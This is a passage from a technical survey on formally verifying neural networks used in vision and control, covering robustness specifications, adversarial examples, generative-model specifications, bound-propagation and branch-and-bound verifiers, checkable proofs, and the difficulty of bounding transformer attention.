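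The most important step in the argument is the claim that no definition exists, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains as a "grounding problem". Suppose a rule says that an upright figure with a head, a torso and two legs is a pedestrian. To check an image against this rule, a program needs definitions of heads and legs, which are just as hard to express in pixels. The rule also misses a person standing behind a parked car and wrongly accepts a picture of a person on the side of a bus. A second neural network could serve as the definition, but it would make mistakes of its own, and an attacker might fool both networks with the same image.

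No one has managed to write a definition, which is evidence that it is impossible but not proof. The argument is strong for pedestrians, who vary widely in shape, clothing and posture. It is weaker for flat, standardised objects. A stop sign has a prescribed shape and colour, and a runway has known dimensions, so engineers can use geometry to predict much of how they will look from a given position.

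It also applies only to proofs. People can label 5,000 photographs, which is enough to test a detector, but they can't label every image it might receive. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes accepting other kinds of specification for learned components, as long as their meaning is formally defined and software can reason about them automatically. Researchers have developed several such kinds of specification.

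### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The most widely studied substitute grew out of the discovery, published in 2013, that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a classic case in which faint noise changed a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Researchers call such images *adversarial examples*.

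To find an adversarial example, an attacker typically calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, and repeats. Suppose a unit takes all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Changing every value by 1/255 in the harmful direction shifts the unit's sum by 3,072 × 0.05 / 255, or about 0.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.01, so testing with noisy images can easily miss the weakness.

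*Local robustness* rules out such examples around one image. A network F is locally robust at an image *x* if

`for every image x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x)`

The double bars stand for a distance, usually the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation size. With ε = 1/255, each of the 3,072 values can go down one brightness level, stay the same or go up one. That gives up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. There are too many to test one by one, but a verifier can analyze them as one set.

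Local robustness can be specified without defining a pedestrian because it only compares the network's answers with each other. This also means a network can be robust and wrong, as when it labels every image "road". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts a test image only if the network labels it correctly and a verifier has proved local robustness there. Even then, the guarantee covers only images very close to the ones tested, and a photograph of the same street taken a second later will usually differ too much to be covered.

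Whoever writes a property for a detector must also choose which outputs matter. One benchmark in the 2025 contest requires at least one of a small YOLO detector's boxes to still report the original object with enough confidence after any permitted change. The detector could meet this requirement and still add false boxes elsewhere or stop detecting a second pedestrian.

### Whether small pixel changes are worth certifying

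Critics argue that local robustness is too weak a requirement because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. For instance, researchers have made vision systems read stop signs as speed limit signs by sticking patches on the stop signs. Critics also argue that the requirement is too strong in another respect, since it protects against an attacker who can adjust every pixel separately, which requires complete control over the model's input. Mangal and colleagues, who defend this kind of certification, acknowledge that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defences.

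They present local robustness as a minimum requirement. If noise that a person can't see changes the answer, the network must be relying on something other than the object. They compare this to a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. A proof also rules out any successful attack that changes the input by up to ε, whereas a defence that withstands every known attack may fail against a new one.

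The proof also makes certified accuracy a lower bound on the network's accuracy under any attack of size ε, provided that no permitted change alters an image's true label and that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. If certified accuracy is 60% over the whole distribution of images, no such attack can push accuracy below 60%. Certified accuracy measured on test images has the usual sampling error, and the bound applies only while new images come from the same distribution.

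Mangal and colleagues also cite studies of vision-based control systems in which classifiers tended to be more accurate on images where they were locally robust, and more accurate perception led to stronger guarantees for the system. This suggests that robustness helps, but a correlation does not show that making a detector more robust will make a car safer.

The property covers little of what a road vehicle will meet, as critics say. It is still worth studying because the same tools can handle more realistic changes once someone has described those changes with a few numbers.

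### Specifications for camera movement

When a car brakes, its camera tilts. Even a small tilt can turn a pixel at the edge of a sign from black to white. An ε large enough to include the tilted image would also allow almost any other image, so no useful network could pass. Geometric specifications avoid this by varying the position and angle of the camera instead of the individual pixels.

MetaRoom, another of the contest's benchmarks, starts from dense three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes. A program calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves slightly. The verifier must prove that the network's label, one of 20, stays the same for every image within those ranges. Five of the six tools that entered proved at least 92 of the 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

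Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, allow much larger movements and need no scan, provided that the object is flat. For a flat surface, the camera's movement determines a 3 × 3 matrix H, called a *homography*, that gives the new position of every point. A point at (u₀, v₀) in the original image moves to the horizontal position

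`u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)`

and a similar formula gives the vertical position. The division produces perspective, which makes the far side of a sign look smaller.

As the camera turns, each pixel in the new image takes its colour from a different point in the original, so its value follows a curve. The program samples this curve and draws straight lines above and below it. It uses a limit on how fast the curve can change to calculate how far the curve could go past the lines between samples, and shifts the lines outward by that amount. A verifier can use the shifted lines as bounds on the pixel's value.

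The method assumes that nothing blocks the view and that the lens is well understood. It suits signs, road markings and runways. It doesn't work for a pedestrian when the camera moves sideways, because the person then hides a different part of the background. If the camera only rotates, the method works for any scene.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification contest on 100 images per dataset. For handwritten digits, they certified 76% of images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10. For traffic signs, they certified no images under any of six kinds of movement, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to a metre. These networks were already known to be fragile under small pixel changes, so the result does not mean that every sign classifier would fail. The verifier also ran out of time in 178 cases.

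Their most practical example is a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified only 16% of test images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. An aircraft on approach covers 10 centimetres in a few milliseconds. The classifier may not fail on an uncertified image, because the line bounds also admit some images that no camera movement would produce. Still, the results give the classifier's developers, who had not trained it for robustness, a specific weakness to investigate.

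### Checking outputs against each other

Other specifications concern only the outputs. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) check whether the runway corners a network predicts fit the runway's known shape. Their program finds the camera position and angle that best explain the predicted corners, then calculates where the real corners would appear from there. It rejects the prediction if the mismatch is large compared with the uncertainty the network predicted for each corner. They adapted the method from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to detect faulty signals.

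With four corners, the network predicts eight coordinates. The camera's position and angle have six unknowns, leaving only two independent checks. If one corner is far out of place, the shape usually no longer fits. But if the network puts all four corners where they would appear if the aircraft were 20 metres further left, the shape fits perfectly and the program accepts a wrong position.

Similar rules could reject a detected pedestrian who is ten metres tall or who jumps across the road between frames. They can't catch a pedestrian the detector never finds, because there is no output to check.

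### Using a generative model to define the images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, took on the missing definition more directly by training a second network to produce the images. They studied a system that steers a Cessna along a runway at 5 metres per second using a camera on the wing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, *p*, and its heading error, θ. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

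`φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ`

With *p* in metres and the angles in degrees, an aircraft 5 metres from the centre line and pointing 2 degrees away from it steers back at 4.6 degrees. The team wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it moves towards the centre. Both requirements are easy to state using *p* and θ, but the network receives an image with 128 pixels. A specification would have to define which such images look like a runway.

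The team trained a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) on 10,000 images it collected from the flight simulator X-Plane, covering a 200-metre stretch of one runway. In a GAN, a generator produces images while a second network learns to distinguish them from the training images, and competing with each other improves both. This generator takes *p*, θ and two extra numbers as input. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as whether a centre-line dash is in view. The team then trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because most verification tools could not handle the original.

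Next, they connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes four numbers and produces the estimates that set the steering angle, so it can be verified in much the same way as ACAS Xu. The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the possible values of *p* and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
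3. From those angles, calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach next.

To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program marks every cell more than 10 metres from the centre line as a failure, then marks any cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell will stay on the runway. The unmarked cells span the full width of the runway when the heading error is fairly small. The marked cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. For the second requirement, the team proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, and pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays close to it.

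These guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. To measure what it leaves out, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. The match was generally close, and in the worst case the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. A rejected version of the generator had missed large sections of the centre-line dashes. The proof doesn't cover any training image that the generator can't reproduce exactly. The team suggests that future work add small pixel changes to the generated images, as local robustness properties do, which could close part of this gap.

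The gap between the training images and reality is larger. The images all come from a simulator, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) also shrinks the original colour images from 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 pixels in grey before the controller receives them. That may be enough detail to follow a painted line, but a distant pedestrian would not be visible.

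*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents an improved image generator whose extra inputs stand for physical quantities such as lighting. An engineer can therefore read the specification as "for every position and every lighting level in this range". The two extra numbers in the taxiing study had no physical meaning. On taxiing images not used in training, the new generator scored up to 0.904 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.849 for the network that Katz and colleagues verified.

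Akinwande and colleagues also analysed a simulated emergency-braking system, dividing its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification* had left 3,868 cells undecided with an older generator that draws greyscale images. With the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding at least one unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. With their own generator, which draws colour images, they have decided just over 80% so far.

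They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces. They can only compare its output with sample images, which in this study also came from a simulator. However rigorous the proof is, its relevance to a real vehicle therefore depends on testing how well the generator matches the real camera.

### How partial specifications catch faults

A partial specification is more useful for finding faults than for proving safety. A detector can satisfy every property described here and still miss a pedestrian. But if it violates a property that any acceptable detector must have, the counterexample reveals a fault, even if the rest of the specification is incomplete. For example, the 47 counterexamples for ACAS Xu did not depend on a full definition of safe flight.

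Partial specifications can also reveal weaknesses that test scores do not show. The 2025 contest included three traffic-sign networks that classify between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly. The benchmark allowed changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels per pixel, with nine cases at each size. The winning tool found counterexamples in 43 of the 45 cases, including at least seven of the nine that allowed a change of only one level.

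## How a verifier proves a property of a network

Most specifications for a network say that some output must stay within a limit for every input in a set. For local robustness, the output is the correct label's score minus another label's score, and it must stay above zero. A verifier calculates a bound on the output that holds for every input in the set.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand:

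`h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)`
`h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)`
`y = h1 + h2`

Each input can be anything from −1 to 1, and the claim to prove is that *y* always stays below 2.5.

### Two cases for every ReLU

A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive. When its input is negative, it is *inactive* and outputs 0. (At exactly 0, either label fits.) Two ReLUs give four cases, and in each one *y* is a weighted sum of the inputs.

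| h1 | h2 | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 2 and the claim is true.

Solver-based verifiers automate this by writing the choice of case into the equations. One common encoding, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe, adds a variable *b1* that must be 0 or 1 and a spare variable *s1*:

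`h1 − s1 = x1 + x2, with h1 ≥ 0 and s1 ≥ 0`
`h1 ≤ 2 · (1 − b1)`
`s1 ≤ 2 · b1`

Setting *b1* to 0 forces *s1* to 0, so *h1* equals x1 + x2 and the ReLU is active. Setting *b1* to 1 forces *h1* to 0. The 2 is the largest absolute value x1 + x2 can reach. The solver then looks for values that satisfy all the equations and *y* ≥ 2.5. Any such values are a counterexample to the claim, and showing that none exist proves it.

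A solver that tried every combination of cases for *n* ReLUs would face 2ⁿ of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids many of these splits. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs the violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into cases only when repairs keep failing. *Reluplex* proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Earlier purpose-built tools could handle only very small networks, for example with 10 to 20 hidden units.

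### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also showed why a method that quickly verifies every network is unlikely to exist. They turned a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. No known method is fast on every formula.

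With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the logic exactly:

`not a = 1 − a`
`a or b or c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)`

If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause is 0. If at least one of them is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause is 1. The network's output is the sum of its clauses. Sälzer and Lange give an example with three clauses, which in other letters is

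`(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)`

Making B and C true and the others false satisfies every clause, so the output is 3. In general, the output can equal the number of clauses only if the formula can be true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

A network accepts any number as input, however, so the construction also has to exclude values such as 0.4. Sälzer and Lange found that the part of the 2017 proof meant to do this doesn't work, and repaired it by requiring

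`ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2) = 1/2`

The left side is the distance from *a* to 1/2, so only 0 and 1 satisfy the equation. They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which shows that a counterexample can be checked quickly. The theorem still holds, and they showed that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

NP-completeness doesn't mean that every trained network is hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange note that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, verification time grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network.

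### Bounds that avoid the cases

The fastest verifiers start by calculating a bound that may be too cautious, without splitting anything. The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit:

1. x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, and so does x1 − x2.
2. After the ReLUs, *h1* and *h2* each lie between 0 and 2.
3. Their sum *y* lies between 0 and 4.

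A bound of 4 doesn't prove that *y* stays below 2.5. The bound is loose because the verifier computes each unit's interval separately, even though both units share the same inputs. *h1* reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and *h2* reaches 2 only when x2 is −1, so they can't both reach 2 on the same input.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. If the ReLU's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, the line through the two end points is

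`ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)`

Here *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, which gives ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting this for both units gives

`y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3`

The x2 terms cancel, as they should, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. It is still not enough.

CROWN, a method from 2018, does this for whole networks. It starts with a formula for the output and substitutes backwards, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. To get an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with a line above it if the unit's weight in the formula is positive, or a line below it if the weight is negative. Nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication, so a GPU can bound many units at once. The method also extends to other functions, including those in attention, given suitable lines above and below them.

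There is a choice of line below a ReLU, because α · z never exceeds ReLU(z) for any slope α between 0 and 1. The choice can matter a lot. Using the same slope for both units in the example gives

`y ≥ α · (x1 + x2) + α · (x1 − x2) = 2α · x1 ≥ −2α`

A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2, a slope of 1/2 gives −1, and a slope of 0 gives 0, which is the true minimum. In a larger network, the best slope differs from unit to unit. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much like training but with the network's weights held fixed. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can't make the result unsound. Better slopes don't help with the claim about 2.5, because that bound uses only the upper lines.

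### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately. This combination is called *branch and bound*. Splitting on *h1* in the example gives two branches:

- *h1* inactive: y ≤ 0 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which proves the claim in this branch.
- *h1* active: y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3, which does not.

Only the second branch needs another split, on *h2*. With both units active, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, and with *h2* inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. The proof needs three final cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound near the top of the tree can remove billions of cases.

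Each branch also has a condition, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 when *h1* is active. β-CROWN multiplies these conditions by adjustable weights, called β, and adds them to the bound, so that inputs outside the branch affect the bound less.

The number of remaining cases depends on how many units are *unstable*, meaning that their input could be either positive or negative. If x1 lay between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums would always be positive, so both units would be stable and the verifier would not need to split the problem into cases. Allowing larger changes to an image usually makes more units unstable. The table shows the worst case, assuming that a computer checks a million cases a second.

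| Unstable ReLUs | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 microseconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 6 × 10⁷⁶ years |

A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x2 into four equal strips and recalculates the lines in each, the upper bounds are 2.3 for the two inner strips and 2.4 for the two outer ones, which again proves the claim. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. It is impractical for an image with a million pixel values, so verifiers usually split ReLUs in image networks instead.

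*Cutting planes* reuse what the search has learned. In the example, once the verifier has dealt with the first branch, it knows that any counterexample must have *h1* active. In a larger network, such a fact usually involves several units, for example that no counterexample has unit 1 inactive and unit 7 active. If *a* is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the verifier can add this as

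`a1 + (1 − a7) ≥ 1`

The new constraint tightens the bounds in every other branch where it applies.

α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques, and Kaulen and colleagues list it as the winner of the 2025 verification contest. For smaller networks it also uses the 0-or-1 encoding described above, with tight bounds from α-CROWN to help the solver.

### Clip-and-Verify

The newest part of the 2025 winner makes use of bounds that earlier versions threw away. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 fails to prove the claim for the whole set of inputs, but it does prove it wherever x1 is below 0.5. Only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 still need checking. For these, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −0.5 and 2, so the line above each ReLU becomes 0.8·z + 0.4, and

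`y ≤ 0.8 · (x1 + x2) + 0.4 + 0.8 · (x1 − x2) + 0.4 = 1.6 · x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4`

This proves the claim without splitting any ReLU.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) call this *relaxed clipping* in *Clip-and-Verify*. It shrinks the input ranges, which tightens the bounds on every unit with little computation. In one of their networks, with 800 to 1,600 unstable units, updating the bounds this way takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recalculating them from scratch.

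*Complete clipping* is more precise and costs more. Suppose *h1* is active, so that y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. The inputs left to check satisfy 3·x1 + x2 ≥ 3, which is a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2/3, 1). Relaxed clipping encloses the triangle in a rectangle, where x1 + x2 could be as low as 2/3. Complete clipping works with the triangle itself and finds the true minimum, 1. It does so by maximising a function of a single number β ≥ 0:

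`D(β) = 3β − |1 − 3β| − |1 − β|`

Every value of *D* is a lower bound on x1 + x2, and the highest value is exact when there is one constraint. The graph of *D* is made of straight pieces that meet at β = 1/3, where *D* is 1/3, and at β = 1, where *D* is 1, so the program only has to examine those two points. With several constraints, the program adjusts one β at a time. Zhou and colleagues found this about 880 times faster than a leading general-purpose solver, with similar accuracy.

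They measured the savings on three contest benchmarks that verifiers usually handle by splitting the inputs. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of learned controllers) | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
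| nn4sys (networks used in computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the lsnc benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, a figure that is often quoted. The time fell by only 27%, because each subproblem took about 20 times as long. On the nn4sys benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but still made the verifier slower.

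Clipping helps most on problems that verifiers previously could not solve. For a controller that stabilises a simulated drone, the verifier without clipping ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. With a larger set of starting positions, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

Clipping also combines well with cutting planes. On oval22, a benchmark of small image classifiers on which at most 29 properties can be true, branch and bound alone proved 20. Adding cutting planes raised this to 25, and adding clipping as well raised it to 27. Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the contest every year from 2021 to 2025.

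### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a large program, and it may contain bugs or make rounding errors. Anyone can check a counterexample it reports by running the network on that input, but there is usually nothing to check when it reports that no counterexample exists. Under the contest rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a claim of "proved" stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

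A *proof-producing* verifier records its reasoning so that a much simpler program, the checker, can confirm it. The record is a tree with the same splits as the search. At the end of each branch it gives a list of multipliers that turn the branch's equations and limits into an obvious contradiction. Take the branch where both ReLUs are active, and suppose that a counterexample exists, so *y* ≥ 2.5. The proof tells the checker to

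1. add the equations y = h1 + h2, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, which gives y = 2·x1;
2. multiply the limit x1 ≤ 1 by 2, which gives 2·x1 ≤ 2 and so y ≤ 2;
3. compare this with y ≥ 2.5, which is impossible.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. A solver has to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. In the branch where *h1* is inactive, *h2* can't exceed 2 because x1 − x2 can't. This bound depends on a ReLU, which is not linear, so the proof also has to include it as a separate *lemma* with its own justification.

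Most of the lemmas in a large proof turn out to be unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which lemmas each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. They then delete further lemmas where the contradiction would still hold without them. In the example, the limits contradict each other by 0.5, so a lemma that had tightened a limit by less than that could be deleted.

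On ACAS Xu, minimisation cut the average proof from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000. Checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8, while verification took 11% longer. Without minimisation, 57 of 180 problems ran out of memory. Deleting unused lemmas during the search prevented all of these failures and raised the number of solved problems from 123 to 151. The best contest tools still did much better, solving every ACAS Xu instance in minutes, though on more powerful hardware. Isac and colleagues used one processor and allowed five hours.

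Their image classifier for handwritten digits has 1,750 ReLUs. Checking a proof took an average of 27 minutes, compared with 21 minutes to find it. Minimisation cut the checking time to about 4 minutes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a proof's size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. Proofs will therefore remain large for hard problems.

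Newer designs concentrate on making the checker simple and exact. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that solvers, which nobody then needs to trust, attach a small certificate in exact fractions to each step. It proves that a contradiction in *d* dimensions never needs more than *d* + 1 constraints, which limits the size of each certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces the check for a linear bound to three conditions. To prove that g·v ≤ β follows from a list of limits Av ≤ b, the certificate supplies multipliers λ, and the checker confirms that

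`λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β`

Logic solvers are further ahead than network verifiers in producing proofs that can be checked independently. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes proof formats in which every step names the earlier facts it uses, in order. Because the checker never has to search, it is small enough for engineers to verify. Certificates for networks could make the same kind of checking possible. This would remove the need to trust the verifier's arithmetic, but would not account for rounding in the deployed network.

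### Reusing proofs

Engineers usually run a verifier several times on related questions. To find the largest perturbation size at which an image is safe, for example, they try one size after another, and most tools start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps the combinations of active and inactive units that earlier runs ruled out. If no counterexample in a set of inputs has *h1* inactive, then none in any part of that set does either. The reverse doesn't hold, so a run can reuse only the exclusions from sets that contain its own.

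They tested this on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The average time to find the largest safe perturbation fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. The gain was larger for a spacecraft docking problem that required splitting the inputs repeatedly, where the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. For a third task, finding which pixels of a traffic sign determine its label, only 70 of 1,000 images produced anything to reuse, and the final answers were barely better.

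Another approach stores results from the middle of a network. In the example, *y* is certain to stay below 2.5 if *h1* and *h2* are both at most 1.2. If a later question limits x1 to between 0 and 0.9 and x2 to between −0.3 and 0.3, neither unit can exceed 1.2, and the verifier can stop there. Such a stored range is called a *template*. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, estimate the speedup as

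`speedup = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ · (L − k) / L)`

where ρ is the share of questions that fit a template, *L* the number of layers and *k* the layer where the template sits. Take a seven-layer network with a template after layer 2 and an overhead of 10%. If 40% of questions fit, the verifier runs 1.23 times as fast, but if only 10% fit, it runs about 3% slower.

A template must allow for every unit that is unstable in any question it covers. If different questions make different units unstable, the template becomes too broad for the verifier to prove anything from it. Das and colleagues found that the benefit of templates varies widely with how a network was trained. Their tool, FastCert, samples a few questions first and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the existing template method, so this kind of reuse saves a modest amount of time at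 best on the problems they studied.

### Breaking a network into parts

Engineers make large programs manageable by verifying their parts separately. The most direct way to do this with a network is to cut it between two layers. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) does this to fit networks onto special-purpose hardware that can hold only small problems. It bounds the first part with a range for each unit and runs the compute-intensive search only on the second part. The result is sound but may be loose. Cutting the example after the ReLUs lets *h1* and *h2* vary independently between 0 and 2, so even a perfect analysis of the second part gives 4.

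In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) divide a trained classifier into smaller networks that each recognise some of the classes. Earlier work judged such divisions by test accuracy. Lee and colleagues require the parts together to agree with the original network near its decision boundaries, where a small change to the input can change the label. Inputs near these boundaries matter most for a robustness proof.

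Language transformers largely met this requirement, and verification scaled better on their parts than on the whole model. Convolutional networks and vision transformers often failed it, so a proof about their parts may not hold for the deployed model. Even when a model passes, the evidence comes from sampled inputs and allows the parts to disagree with the original at a small rate, so engineers would need a separate proof that the two always agree.

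## How far exact verification reaches on vision models

The bounding methods described so far work best when a layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. Convolutional networks consist mostly of such layers, with ReLUs between them, and verifiers have proved properties of some with millions of parameters. Vision transformers also multiply uncertain values by each other, which makes the bounds on their outputs much looser. The transformer classifiers in the annual verification contest have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

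### Why attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer

In a convolution, multiplying a pixel value between 0 and 1 by a weight of 3 gives a product between 0 and 3. Each attention score is a sum of query entries multiplied by key entries, and both change when the image changes.

Suppose a query entry is *q* = *x* and a key entry is *k* = 1 − *x*, where *x* is a pixel value between 0 and 1. Their product has a maximum of 0.25, at *x* = 0.5. A verifier that uses only the separate ranges of *q* and *k*, each from 0 to 1, computes an upper bound of 1, which is four times the true maximum.

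Linear bound propagation keeps track of *x*, but it needs a linear formula that is never below the product. If *q* lies between q_L and q_U, and *k* between k_L and k_U, there are two natural choices:

`q·k ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U`
`q·k ≤ k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L`

In the example, the first formula limits the product to at most *x*, and the second limits it to at most 1 − *x*. Either one alone allows a product of 1, but together they limit it to the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, which is at most 0.5. If the verifier also splits the range of *x* at 0.5 and recalculates both formulas in each half, the bound falls to exactly 0.25. Splitting is easy for one product, but the largest DINOv3 model computes about 170 billion products for its attention scores alone on a 512 × 512 image.

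The softmax causes a different problem because each patch's weight depends on the scores of all the others. In the earlier example, a patch on a pedestrian's knee had scores of 2, 1 and 0 with patches of coat, shoe and road. If each score can move by 0.5 in either direction, the coat's weight lies between 0.42 and 0.84, the shoe's between 0.11 and 0.47, and the road's between 0.04 and 0.21. A verifier that treats these ranges separately allows the weights to add up to 1.52, although the real total is always 1. If the values being averaged are 1 for the coat, 0.5 for the shoe and 0 for the road, the separate ranges give an upper bound of 1.08, which is higher than any of the values and well above the true maximum of 0.90.

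Transformers also rescale each patch's features, usually with *layer normalisation*:

`LN(x) = g · (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + c) + b`

Here *g* and *b* are learned constants and *c* is a small number that prevents division by zero. The divisor depends on the image, so it is uncertain too. If the top and bottom of the fraction each lie between 1 and 2, a verifier that treats them separately will bound the ratio between 0.5 and 2. But if a change in the image scales both by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change.

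These errors build up because the bounds from one block become the input ranges for the next. If each block doubled the width of the bounds, three blocks would make them 8 times too wide, and DINOv3's 40 blocks would make them about a trillion times too wide.

### Tighter bounds on attention

Three papers from 2026 reduce this looseness in different ways. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two linear formulas for a product. Taking the smaller of the two is not a linear operation, so a verifier can't pass the result on directly. But it can be written with a ReLU, because the smaller of *a* and *b* is a − ReLU(a − b). In the example, this gives

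`q·k ≤ x − ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ x − α · (2x − 1)`

for any slope α between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives the first formula and a slope of 1 gives the second. A slope of 1/2 gives 0.5 for every *x*, so a single linear bound is now as good as the two together. The verifier can search for good slopes just as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

Liu and colleagues tested a fast version, which picks one of the two formulas by a simple rule, and a slower one, which searches for the best slopes. On 1,400 robustness problems for ten small text classifiers, their bounds were usually more precise than the established method's, but they took longer to compute.

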